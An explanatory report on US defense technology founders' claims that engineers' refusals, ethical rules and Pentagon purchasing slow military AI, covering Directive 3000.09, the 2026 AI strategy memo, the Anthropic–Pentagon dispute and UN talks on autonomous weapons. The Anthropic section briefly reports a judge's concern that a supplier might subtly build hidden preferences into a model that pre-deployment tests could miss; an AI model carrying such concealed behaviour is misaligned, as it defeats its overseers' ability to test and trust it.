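# Defense technology founders on ethics and bureaucracy as brakes on US military AI

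## The founders and the rules they object to

Since about 2018, the heads of several US defense technology companies have argued publicly that the United States adopts military AI too slowly and that China gains from the delay. They blame engineers who will not work on weapons, ethical limits on what weapons may do, and budgeting and purchasing practices at the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since 2025).

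Complaints about how the Pentagon buys technology are older than the founders' companies. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* starts its account with a 1993 Pentagon dinner where Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry told contractors to expect deep and lasting cuts. Mergers followed, and five large firms now receive about a third of the Pentagon's annual contract obligations. Silicon Valley, which had grown with defense funding, turned to consumer products. Palantir, founded in 2003, sold to the military and the intelligence agencies instead, and younger companies followed it.

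| Founder | Company | Present role | What the company sells to the military | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Karp | Palantir | Chief executive | Software that combines data for battlefield awareness and targeting | Engineers and AI companies refuse military work |
| Palmer Luckey | Anduril | Co-founder | Drones, missiles and other autonomous systems | Ethical limits on autonomous weapons cost lives |
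| Trae Stephens | Anduril | Co-founder; partner at the venture firm Founders Fund | As above | The Pentagon's way of buying shuts out new suppliers |
| Alexandr Wang | Scale AI, which he has left | AI chief at Meta | Labeled training data and AI software | The Pentagon spends too little on AI and wastes its data |
| Ryan and Brandon Tseng | Shield AI | Co-founders | Drones and software that flies aircraft without a pilot | The Pentagon budgets too little for autonomy |

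All of these founders have had a commercial stake in the changes they ask for. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists examined nine AI firms with ties to recent Pentagon awards and found that their spending on defense lobbying had risen from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Traditional contractors still spend far more on lobbying.

### Three complaints

Between them, the founders make three different complaints, and they disagree about how much a weapon should do without human involvement.

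The refusal complaint is about people outside government. The usual example is Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, the Pentagon program to analyze drone footage with AI, and the latest is the AI company Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026. The ethics complaint is about limits on weapons. Founders argue that requiring a person to take part in the decision to fire may lead to more deaths, or may weaken deterrence because an enemy expects a slower response. The purchasing complaint, which doesn't depend on the other two, is that the Pentagon plans its budgets years ahead, favors established contractors and takes too long to sign contracts.

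Evidence that one of these obstacles slows military AI seldom shows that another does. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, binds Pentagon offices and military commands. It does not require companies to sell to the military or engineers to stay in their jobs. A staff protest at Google is therefore not evidence that the directive delays weapons, and repealing the directive would not bring back engineers who left.

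Purchasing can speed up while the weapons rules stay the same. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that programs of record are built for scale, not speed. A program of record is a purchase with its own continuing line in the defense budget, which a new supplier needs to last. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, also reported that since July 2025 his office had cut the time to award one flexible kind of contract from years to as little as 45 days. That figure is a best case, reported by the official responsible for the awards. Still, the weapons directive dates from 2023 and did not change in those months, so it cannot explain why the awards had been slow before.

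The founders add a claim about China to each complaint. Evidence that the Pentagon buys slowly does not prove that China buys faster, and estimates of Chinese spending are rough.

### What the Pentagon's rules require

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. They cover all its uses of AI, weapons included:

- **Responsible:** staff exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
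- **Equitable:** the Pentagon takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand the technology, and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.
- **Reliable:** each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the Pentagon tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as the system lasts.
- **Governable:** engineers build systems so that people can detect unintended behavior and can disengage or switch off a system that shows it.

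None of the five forbids a type of weapon. The more specific rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Its central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and legal review. These requirements apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon within the directive's scope. Some autonomous weapons must also pass a senior review, and a program office can determine in a few steps whether its weapon needs one.

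It starts with scope. The directive leaves out cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides by hand.

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Under the 2023 text, such a group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not every tank of a given model. A missile sent to find and hit any tank of that model would thus be autonomous, even though a person chose the model. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original policy, considers this the most significant clarification in the revision.

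The office then checks the exemptions. Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack, if an operator supervises them and they fire at equipment, not people;
- weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, on the same two conditions;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

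Any other weapon needs two rounds of approval from three senior officials. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. They check, among other things, that the weapon will keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intends, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that test plans exist, and that lawyers have made a preliminary review. Before fielding, a second approval is required, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the research official. By then, the weapon must have been tested under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and the tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. The weapon needs a new review if a later change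 to its algorithms, targets or operating environment takes it outside what the officials approved.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", and any one of the reviewing officials may request the waiver. Scharre describes the clause as an escape from the approval process. It does not waive requirements elsewhere in the directive, which include the general rule on human judgment, testing, and the legal review that each military service must give its weapons.

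The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", a phrase that appears nowhere in it. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made both points about the 2012 version, and they hold for the current one. On Scharre's reading, the closest thing to a prohibition is that the Pentagon cannot field a weapon with no limits in time and geography. The United States has had weapons with autonomous functions for decades. ARI, an advocacy group that wants tighter rules, lists the Phalanx gun, the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot missiles among them. As late as 2019, the Pentagon said it had not yet required any weapon to undergo the senior review, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

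Critics of autonomous weapons find the directive too permissive. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does nothing to curb the spread of such weapons, and that the Pentagon would not say which ones, if any, it had reviewed. The phrase "appropriate levels" has never had a clear definition, so the Pentagon can decide case by case how much judgment is enough.

### The rules in December 2026

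Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth adopted much of the founders' case in a six-page AI strategy issued on January 9, 2026. The Department of War (2026) holds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo orders the military to field the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It sets up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. It also gives officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services, so that suppliers can no longer forbid lawful uses.

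Sources disagree about whether the memo removed the rule on human judgment. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing*, written after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic in February, says the memo "apparently removed" the rule. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, from July, treats the rule as existing policy.

The two documents support Axios's account. The memo's public text never mentions Directive 3000.09, human judgment in the use of force or the five principles of 2020. When the Pentagon replaced the 2012 directive, it explicitly canceled the old version in the new one, but the January memo contains no such line. The memo's passage on "Responsible AI" is about ideological "tuning" of models and the limits suppliers put on their use.

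Human Rights Watch has reason to worry, because the directive is policy and not statute. On a plain reading, the new board could waive any part of it, including the human-judgment rule, which the directive's own waiver clause does not cover. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove. He also orders his AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo, which has a classified annex. The human-judgment rule therefore survived January, but with weaker protection. Once suppliers can no longer set their own limits, the remaining limits are the law and whatever policy the Pentagon chooses to keep.

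In July 2026, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act in the House. According to Axios, the bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. For five years, commanders would also have to confirm AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. Missile defense would be exempt.

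The bill would go further than the directive in one respect, by setting a condition on a weapon's use as well as its design. But the condition includes the word "or", and if that makes oversight alone enough, a person watching a screen might satisfy the law. ARI argues that such supervision becomes rubber-stamping when machines act faster than people can think. It proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision, with a waiver for commanders and an exclusion for time-critical defenses.

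The Senate Armed Services Committee had already chosen a milder course in the annual defense policy bill it finished drafting on June 10, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would write the directive's review process and human-judgment standard into law, require that operators be able to intervene or end an attack, and create a database of failures and near misses. It would also bar AI from making nuclear launch decisions. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The Republican majority accepted the language, which came largely from a Democratic bill. In October the Center for American Progress was still pressing Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to put strong limits into the final version.

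The administration has meanwhile asked for far more money for autonomous weapons. Its fiscal 2027 request would raise funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon body that develops and buys drones and other uncrewed systems, from about $225 million to about $54.6 billion, a roughly 240-fold increase, according to figures in circulation. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its spending bill, does not give that total. It lists an additional $3 billion for the group to move more of the drone effort into the regular budget, and spreads the money across the military services.

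The gap has much to do with the administration's request for one-time funds for many priorities, which Congress would have to pass in a separate budget bill. Novelly (2026), in *'A terrible risk'*, reported in June that Senate appropriators doubted such a bill would come. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, they argue that companies invest when they see steady annual budgets, and that one-time money undercuts that signal. This resembles the founders' own complaint about purchasing, because a supplier who wants a program of record gets little security from a single large payment. The appropriators add that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous one-time package almost a year after Congress passed it.

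Congress was also late. Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's spending bill (2026) was still a draft awaiting a committee vote in mid-November.

Without waiting for the budget, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, a single headquarters for the military's scattered drone programs. Vincent (2026) obtained an internal memo of November 30, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that sets deadlines of January 7 for naming a commander and October 1, 2027, for initial operations. Congress must authorize a new command of this kind. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate his existing authorities if the legislation does not pass.

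## Alex Karp on engineers who refuse military work

Alex Karp criticizes engineers who refuse military work at greater length than any other founder. In *The Technological Republic*, published in February 2025, Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs, argue that Silicon Valley's engineers owe the United States help with its defense and have mostly withheld it. In April 2026 Palantir condensed the book into 22 points and posted them on X, where they drew 32 million views within days, according to *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

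### The argument of the book

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The American state, and the military in particular, built Silicon Valley.
2. The Valley's engineers then turned away from national purposes to consumer products.
3. AI will replace nuclear weapons as the basis of deterrence.
4. America's adversaries will build AI weapons whatever Americans decide.
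5. Engineers therefore have a duty to help build the software and weapons that the country needs.

The history behind the first premise is accurate for the Cold War. Fairchild Camera and Instrument, whose semiconductor division helped found Silicon Valley's chip industry, built reconnaissance equipment for CIA satellites. For a time after the Second World War, all the Navy's ballistic missiles came from Santa Clara County, California. The Air Force supported the psychologist Joseph Licklider's 1960 paper on how people and computers might think together.

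Karp and Zamiska also cite examples from the founders of the republic. Priou, in *On the Technological Republic*, finds these older examples unconvincing and singles out James Madison's dissections. Madison took nearly forty measurements of an American weasel to test a French naturalist's theory that animals degenerated in the New World. This shows a politician's interest in science, which has little to do with a partnership between government and industry.

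Karp and Zamiska mostly blame culture for the turn to consumer products. They write that the best programmers have never lived through a war, and that many have never met anyone who served in the military. These programmers might lose their friends' approval by working for the Pentagon, but not by building another app. Karp and Zamiska also concede that dysfunction inside government agencies created "seemingly insurmountable barriers to entry" for startups. An engineer who builds apps because the Pentagon is a hopeless customer hasn't refused military work, so the number of engineers working outside defense is a poor measure of refusal.

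Palantir ran into the barrier itself and sued the Army in 2016. The Army planned to pay a contractor to develop a new version of its battlefield intelligence system without properly considering software already on the market. Palantir sued under the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, which requires agencies to find out whether commercial products can meet their needs before they pay for new ones. The Court of Federal Claims agreed with Palantir that autumn and barred the Army from awarding the contract until it had complied. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2018. The Army had failed to follow a good rule that already existed, and ethical objections to weapons played no part in the dispute.

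The third and fourth premises are forecasts. "The atomic age is ending," Palantir wrote in one of the 22 points, quoted in DW's *Palantir* (2026). In their book, Karp and his co-author expect drone swarms and robots to dominate the battlefield, and they say adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about whether to build such weapons. The reviewer in RevDem's *America's Discontent with Democracy* (2025) would have liked the two insiders to explain which of China's actions should alarm Americans most. A confident prediction doesn't answer the empirical question of what China actually does.

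The conclusion depends on those forecasts. Palantir's first point is that Silicon Valley owes the country "a moral debt", but an engineer could meet that obligation by writing hospital software. Karp and Zamiska themselves list medical breakthroughs and education reform among the things the Valley neglected. Only the claims about deterrence and adversaries give a reason to build weapons in particular, and even these leave open the terms on which a company should help, a question that became important in 2026.

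Several reviewers have noted that Palantir stands to gain from the book's argument. Robbins writes in *The Technological Republic (Review)* that the book builds slowly toward the conclusion that Palantir is the answer to the world's problems. The book is fairly open about the connection, describing Palantir's work as the action and itself as the beginnings of the theory. This commercial interest doesn't make the argument false, but it is a reason to ask for evidence where the book only asserts. *Our Straussian Techocracy*, in Liberties, argues that the book strains to produce even slightly sophisticated counterarguments. Its example is the chapter on policing, which portrays opponents of facial recognition and armed police drones as comfortable people indifferent to the dangers that others face.

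The 22 points drew harsher reactions because they also cover conscription, the rearming of Germany and Japan, and the claim that some cultures are "regressive and harmful". DW reported that Cas Mudde, a Dutch scholar of populism, called the thread "Technofascism pure!" Such criticism is about Palantir's politics and does not test the claim about engineers.

### Google and Project Maven

Google had supplied image-recognition software to Project Maven, and in spring 2018 thousands of its employees protested, fearing that the work could lead to autonomous weapons. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and it published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons.

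Google let the contract run out. Palantir then took on the work, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes. Stewart (2025) opens a favorable review of the book with this episode, but incorrectly writes that Google "abruptly stopped work".

The episode supports Karp's complaint only if the military lost something because Google left, such as by getting a capability later. A change of supplier doesn't establish that. Google's exit may have caused a delay, since a new supplier has to learn the data and rebuild the software, but the founders who cite the case tend to discuss the protest rather than any harm to the military. Palmer Luckey, for one, objects to the power the episode gave executives, not to lost time.

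Maven prospered despite the protest. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of the program in 2023, made its part a program of record late that year. In 2024 the Army awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for its Maven software. According to DW, the system supplied data for numerous airstrikes during the war against Iran. Karp deplores the engineers' refusal, but his company has been a leading beneficiary of it. The case shows that protest can make a large company give up a contract, but it is weak evidence that protest can deprive the Pentagon of a technology when another company is willing to sell it.

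### What engineers say

Surveys show how common refusal is better than one protest does, though the best-known ones are old. Aiken, Kagan and Page surveyed 160 AI professionals in the United States for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (*"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, 2020). More than three quarters felt positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, and about a quarter felt negative. Respondents were keener on humanitarian projects than on battlefield ones.

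*Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* (Ryseff et al., 2022), a study for the research organization RAND, surveyed software engineers at large technology companies and defense contractors, along with graduates of leading computer science departments. It found no unbridgeable civil-military divide. Most respondents were comfortable with many military uses of AI, and most saw China and Russia as serious threats. Engineers outside the defense industry were noticeably less comfortable with uses involving lethal force.

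Neither survey supports the claim that a generation rejects military work as such. Both partly support Karp, however, because the respondents' reluctance concerns the very weapons he wants built. Both surveys also predate the release of ChatGPT, and a sample of 160 is weak evidence about the few hundred researchers whom a frontier AI company most needs to keep.

Companies have moved further toward military work than these surveys suggest. In February 2025, the month the book appeared, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. American intelligence and defense agencies had been using Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, partly through Palantir, although Karp and Zamiska wrote that it was "not clear" whether the companies building large language models would allow military use at all. By early 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI had all signed contracts with the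 Pentagon.

Not all employees have followed their employers. In March 2026, a group of OpenAI and Google staff, writing in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also lists a supporting brief from retired senior officers and former service secretaries, so engineers were not the only people uneasy about the Pentagon's conduct. Thirteen former Palantir employees published a letter in 2025 criticizing the company's work for the Trump administration.

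### The Anthropic dispute

By 2026 the argument had moved from whether companies would work for the Pentagon to whether they could attach conditions to that work. The fullest account of how Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the undisputed facts.

Anthropic had received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but the terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what the military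 typed into Claude.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The limit on autonomous warfare was stricter than the Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09, which allows autonomous weapons that pass review.

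Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised those concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it did not, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept.

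About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the label soon afterwards and said no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. The label relies on a power Congress created in 2010 to keep adversaries from sabotaging military information systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

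Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, justified the label in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that it had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Michael later said the second charge referred to a December 2025 meeting where Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If that is right, the military had a reasonable practical objection, because a commander cannot wait for a supplier's permission. But the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael was still trading contract language with Amodei and wrote, "we are very close here".

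Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, because the Pentagon had used two statutes. The courts have disagreed since the spring:

| Date (2026) | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal district court, California | Lin rules for Anthropic at a preliminary stage |
| April 8 | Appeals court, Washington | The judges refuse to suspend the label |
| August 27 | Federal district court, California | Lin gives final judgment for Anthropic on most claims |
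| September 25 | Appeals court, Washington | The judges uphold the label, 2–1 |

In April, the Washington judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. As a result, according to MeriTalk, Anthropic could not work for the Pentagon but could still serve other agencies. Contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work.

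In August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it and had denied the company a fair process. Anthropic had shown that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military was running it, and the government no longer disputed this. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor but not to punish Anthropic.

The majority in Washington accepted a broader worry. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin's finding about deployed models doesn't fully answer that fear, because Anthropic trains each new model and could in principle build its preferences in. As a safeguard, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test every new version before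 use, but whether such tests would catch a subtle change is a hard technical question.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take it because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

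The dispute is a poor example of the refusal Karp complains about. Anthropic wanted to keep supplying the military, and had offered to help the Pentagon switch vendors if it preferred one with fewer conditions. The government gave the order that cut off Claude. Hegseth's remark about his many other vendors also suggests that the industry as a whole was not refusing military work.

### Who should set the limits

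Karp was closer to the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon than most commentators, because Palantir was the main route by which the Pentagon used Claude. "It's our stack that runs the LLMs," he told Mathews (2026) in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*. Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company* that losing Claude could force Palantir to rebuild its AI platform around other models in the middle of its contracts. Palantir therefore needed both Anthropic's model and the Pentagon's goodwill.

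At an investors' conference in early March, Karp warned that the government would nationalize AI companies if they took away white-collar jobs while also turning on the military. He expected left and right to unite against the industry. His prediction gives companies a practical reason to cooperate even if they think Anthropic's limits are right. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act makes the prediction somewhat more plausible because it shows that officials had thought about force, although compelling a company to supply a product stops well short of taking it over.

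Karp's position on surveillance was milder than his warning. He told Mathews that the Pentagon had no plans to use these products inside the United States, and that he was "totally in favor" of limits on how domestic agencies use AI. He said Silicon Valley should form a consortium and impose such limits on itself. But he wanted "wide license" for the Pentagon, because China, Russia and Iran would build the weapons anyway. He would favor "very heavy" legal constraints if he knew they would not.

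By Karp's own account, Anthropic's limit on surveillance would have barely restricted the Pentagon, because nobody intended to do what it prohibited. The Pentagon must therefore object to a supplier setting such a limit at all.

Luckey defends that objection on democratic grounds. He argues that elected officials should decide how the military uses technology and to whom a defense company may sell. An executive who goes beyond the law on these questions wants a "corporatocracy", he said in remarks reported by Angelo (2026) in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*. He applied the same reasoning to Google's exit from Maven, and he holds to it regardless of who is president.

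Luckey's argument is stronger than Karp's because it doesn't depend on a forecast about China or on the Pentagon's current plans. It also rules out Karp's consortium. If companies usurp the voters' role when they restrict the Pentagon beyond what the law requires, it is hard to see why they may restrict the police or the immigration authorities. Karp would presumably answer that the danger to Americans is greater at home, but Luckey's point is that executives should not be the ones to judge which limits are wise.

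Anthropic says it never claimed the power Luckey describes. Amodei wrote in February that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But Michael alleged that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one. He said Palantir had told the Pentagon that Anthropic was asking about the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic disputed this. Lin found that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it imposed the label, that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the raid.

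Deciding what to sell the military is also different from deciding what the military may do. A company that declines to provide a service leaves the government free to buy it elsewhere or make its own. Luckey's argument is strongest when the government can do neither easily in practice, because one supplier is far ahead or its product is already built into systems that troops depend on. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a policy group that backed the government in court, argues that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

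Thayer's objection is strong when a supplier changes its terms after the military has come to rely on it. But Anthropic's two limits were in its military terms from the start, and the Pentagon, not Anthropic, asked to change them.

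## Palmer Luckey and Trae Stephens on autonomous weapons and Pentagon purchasing

Palmer Luckey and Trae Stephens founded Anduril with three others in 2017, after Luckey sold his virtual-reality company, Oculus, to Facebook. Luckey mainly disagrees with people who accept weapons but insist that a machine must never decide to fire one, whereas Karp mainly disagrees with engineers who refuse to build weapons at all. Stephens has written more about purchasing, and he draws on an old tradition of Christian thought about war to defend Anduril's weapons.

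### Luckey's argument from accuracy

Luckey has made much the same moral argument since at least 2024. He argues that anyone who is going to kill people has a duty to minimize harm to bystanders by using the most accurate weapon available. Because AI can make a weapon more accurate than the alternatives, someone who refuses it accepts more bystander deaths and cannot claim to be more ethical. "There's no moral high ground in using inferior technology," he told Fox News in December 2025, as quoted by Afifi-Sabet in *Quote of the day by Anduril CEO Palmer Luckey*.

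Luckey defended autonomous weapons in an April 2025 TED talk, which Defence Connect's *No moral high ground in losing autonomous systems war, says Luckey* quotes at length. He argued that an enemy can disable a remotely piloted weapon by jamming its radio link, and that a large war would involve too many weapons for each to have its own operator. He also argued that autonomous weapons have already been in use for decades. Anti-radiation missiles have searched for radar sites since before the Vietnam War, and the guns that protect warships shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for a person.

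Few critics would dispute the duty to spare bystanders, which the laws of war already impose. At Pepperdine University in 2024, Luckey said that a military without jam-resistant weapons would have to use larger bombs. This comparison is easier to dispute because it assumes that the attack will happen either way, when a commander can also decide not to attack. Cheap, accurate weapons may lead commanders to attack more often, so total harm could rise even if each strike harmed fewer bystanders.

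Whether AI is more accurate depends on the weapon and the target. In a May interview for the Hoover Institution (2026), Luckey offered to bet his life that software would never mistake a fishing boat for a Chinese destroyer, because a destroyer's heat, outline, radio emissions and wake are unmistakable. He is probably right, but a destroyer at sea is about the easiest target to identify. It is much harder to tell a fighter from a farmer with a rifle, or an army truck from an aid truck of the same make.

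Luckey also said that engineers can build AI that, unlike a chatbot, responds identically every time. That makes a weapon predictable, which matters for testing, but the software could still misread a scene the same way every time. He told the audience to take his word with "a pound of salt", since he makes billions from arms, and to ask the military units that fly Anduril's aircraft. Those units can describe how the aircraft behave in exercises, but not yet how well the software picks out targets in a war with China.

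Luckey's argument is strongest against a blanket ban. He told the TED audience that the right approach is to go "problem by problem", asking whether a given use is ethical and whether people are taking responsibility for it. Directive 3000.09 already takes roughly that approach, so someone could accept everything Luckey says about accuracy and still support keeping the directive. His real opponents are campaigners for a treaty, members of Congress who want a person to approve every strike, and Brandon Tseng of Shield AI, who thinks the decision to kill should stay with people.

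### The landmine and the school bus

Luckey's favorite example is a landmine. At Pepperdine, according to Gizmodo's *‘I’m a Propagandist’*, he asked what is moral about a mine that can't distinguish a school bus full of children from a Russian tank.

The example shows that a weapon without AI can be worse at discriminating between targets than a weapon with it. It also shows that people have long used weapons that kill with nobody present to decide, so "a machine must never decide" describes existing practice poorly. Anyone who accepts the mine but rejects one with a camera and a working classifier should explain why.

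The comparison with a mine does not show that any particular AI weapon can tell a bus from a tank at night, in smoke, or when the enemy has disguised the tank; only tests can show that. A mine is also an unusually low standard. Most proposed autonomous weapons would replace missiles or drones that have a person watching the target, and a weapon that distinguishes targets better than a mine may still do so less reliably than that person.

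The example also doesn't show who is responsible for a mistake. Investigators can at least ask who laid a mine that destroys a bus and whether laying it there was lawful. But if a classifier labels the bus a tank, the commander may blame the software, the manufacturer may blame the conditions, and the officials who approved the weapon may point to its tests. Luckey is right to ask whether people are taking responsibility, but he doesn't say how to assign it.

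About 160 states belong to the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which prohibits anti-personnel mines, the kind a person sets off. The treaty allows anti-vehicle mines, including those meant for tanks, so most states have not banned the weapon in Luckey's example. The United States has never joined the treaty, and its policy on anti-personnel mines has changed with the president. Barack Obama and Joe Biden confined use of the mines to the Korean Peninsula, and Donald Trump loosened the limits.

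American policy has also reduced the danger from mines without using AI. In 2004 the George W. Bush administration decided to phase out anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines that stay live indefinitely, in favor of mines that destroy or deactivate themselves. A timer can't recognize a school bus, but it keeps the mine from blowing one up years after the war. Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover mines, so it doesn't prevent the military from developing smarter ones either.

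### The claim about the United Nations

Luckey told the Pepperdine audience that many of America's adversaries are running a "shadow campaign" at the United Nations to trick Western countries into keeping AI out of their weapons. In Gizmodo's account, he named no diplomats, documents or votes. In the same conversation, he called himself a propagandist and said, "I'll twist the truth." His claim therefore needs independent support, and there is little in the public record.

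Russia has discouraged a treaty on autonomous weapons, though it would have reason to encourage one if it wanted to bind the West. When the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on these weapons in 2023, Russia voted against it, China abstained and the United States voted in favor. The American position has since moved toward Russia's. Catholic Moral Theology notes that the United States voted against a resolution on the subject in November 2025.

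The clearest test came in Geneva in November 2026, at a conference of the 128 states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Decisions there require consensus, so any member can block one. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, none of which is an American adversary, proposed opening negotiations.

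Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives a specific account of how the text changed, though Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty. Russia had held up the agenda on the first day. Under the draft at about 2 a.m. on the final night, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, because of Russia's objections, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. States have until 2028 to produce the instrument, which may not be binding.

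According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, diplomats told the newspaper that Russia was filibustering while American delegates looked for a statement everyone could accept. But both governments opposed binding rules.

China fits Luckey's claim somewhat better. Bot Mutiny lists it among the states that supported or were open to a new protocol. In 2018 China said it favored a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons but not on their development, and it has since defined unacceptable weapons so narrowly that few real ones would qualify. A suspicious reader could see this as an attempt to restrain other countries without restraining itself. But China did this in open meetings, and many states that favor a treaty are American allies with their own reasons. A covert campaign may also exist, though Luckey has offered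 no evidence of one.

### Stephens on just war

Stephens defends Anduril's work with just war theory, a tradition that began largely with Augustine of Hippo in the early fifth century. Under the theory, going to war requires a just cause, a legitimate authority and the failure of peaceful means. During a war, it requires soldiers to direct attacks at military targets, not civilians (discrimination), and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain (proportionality).

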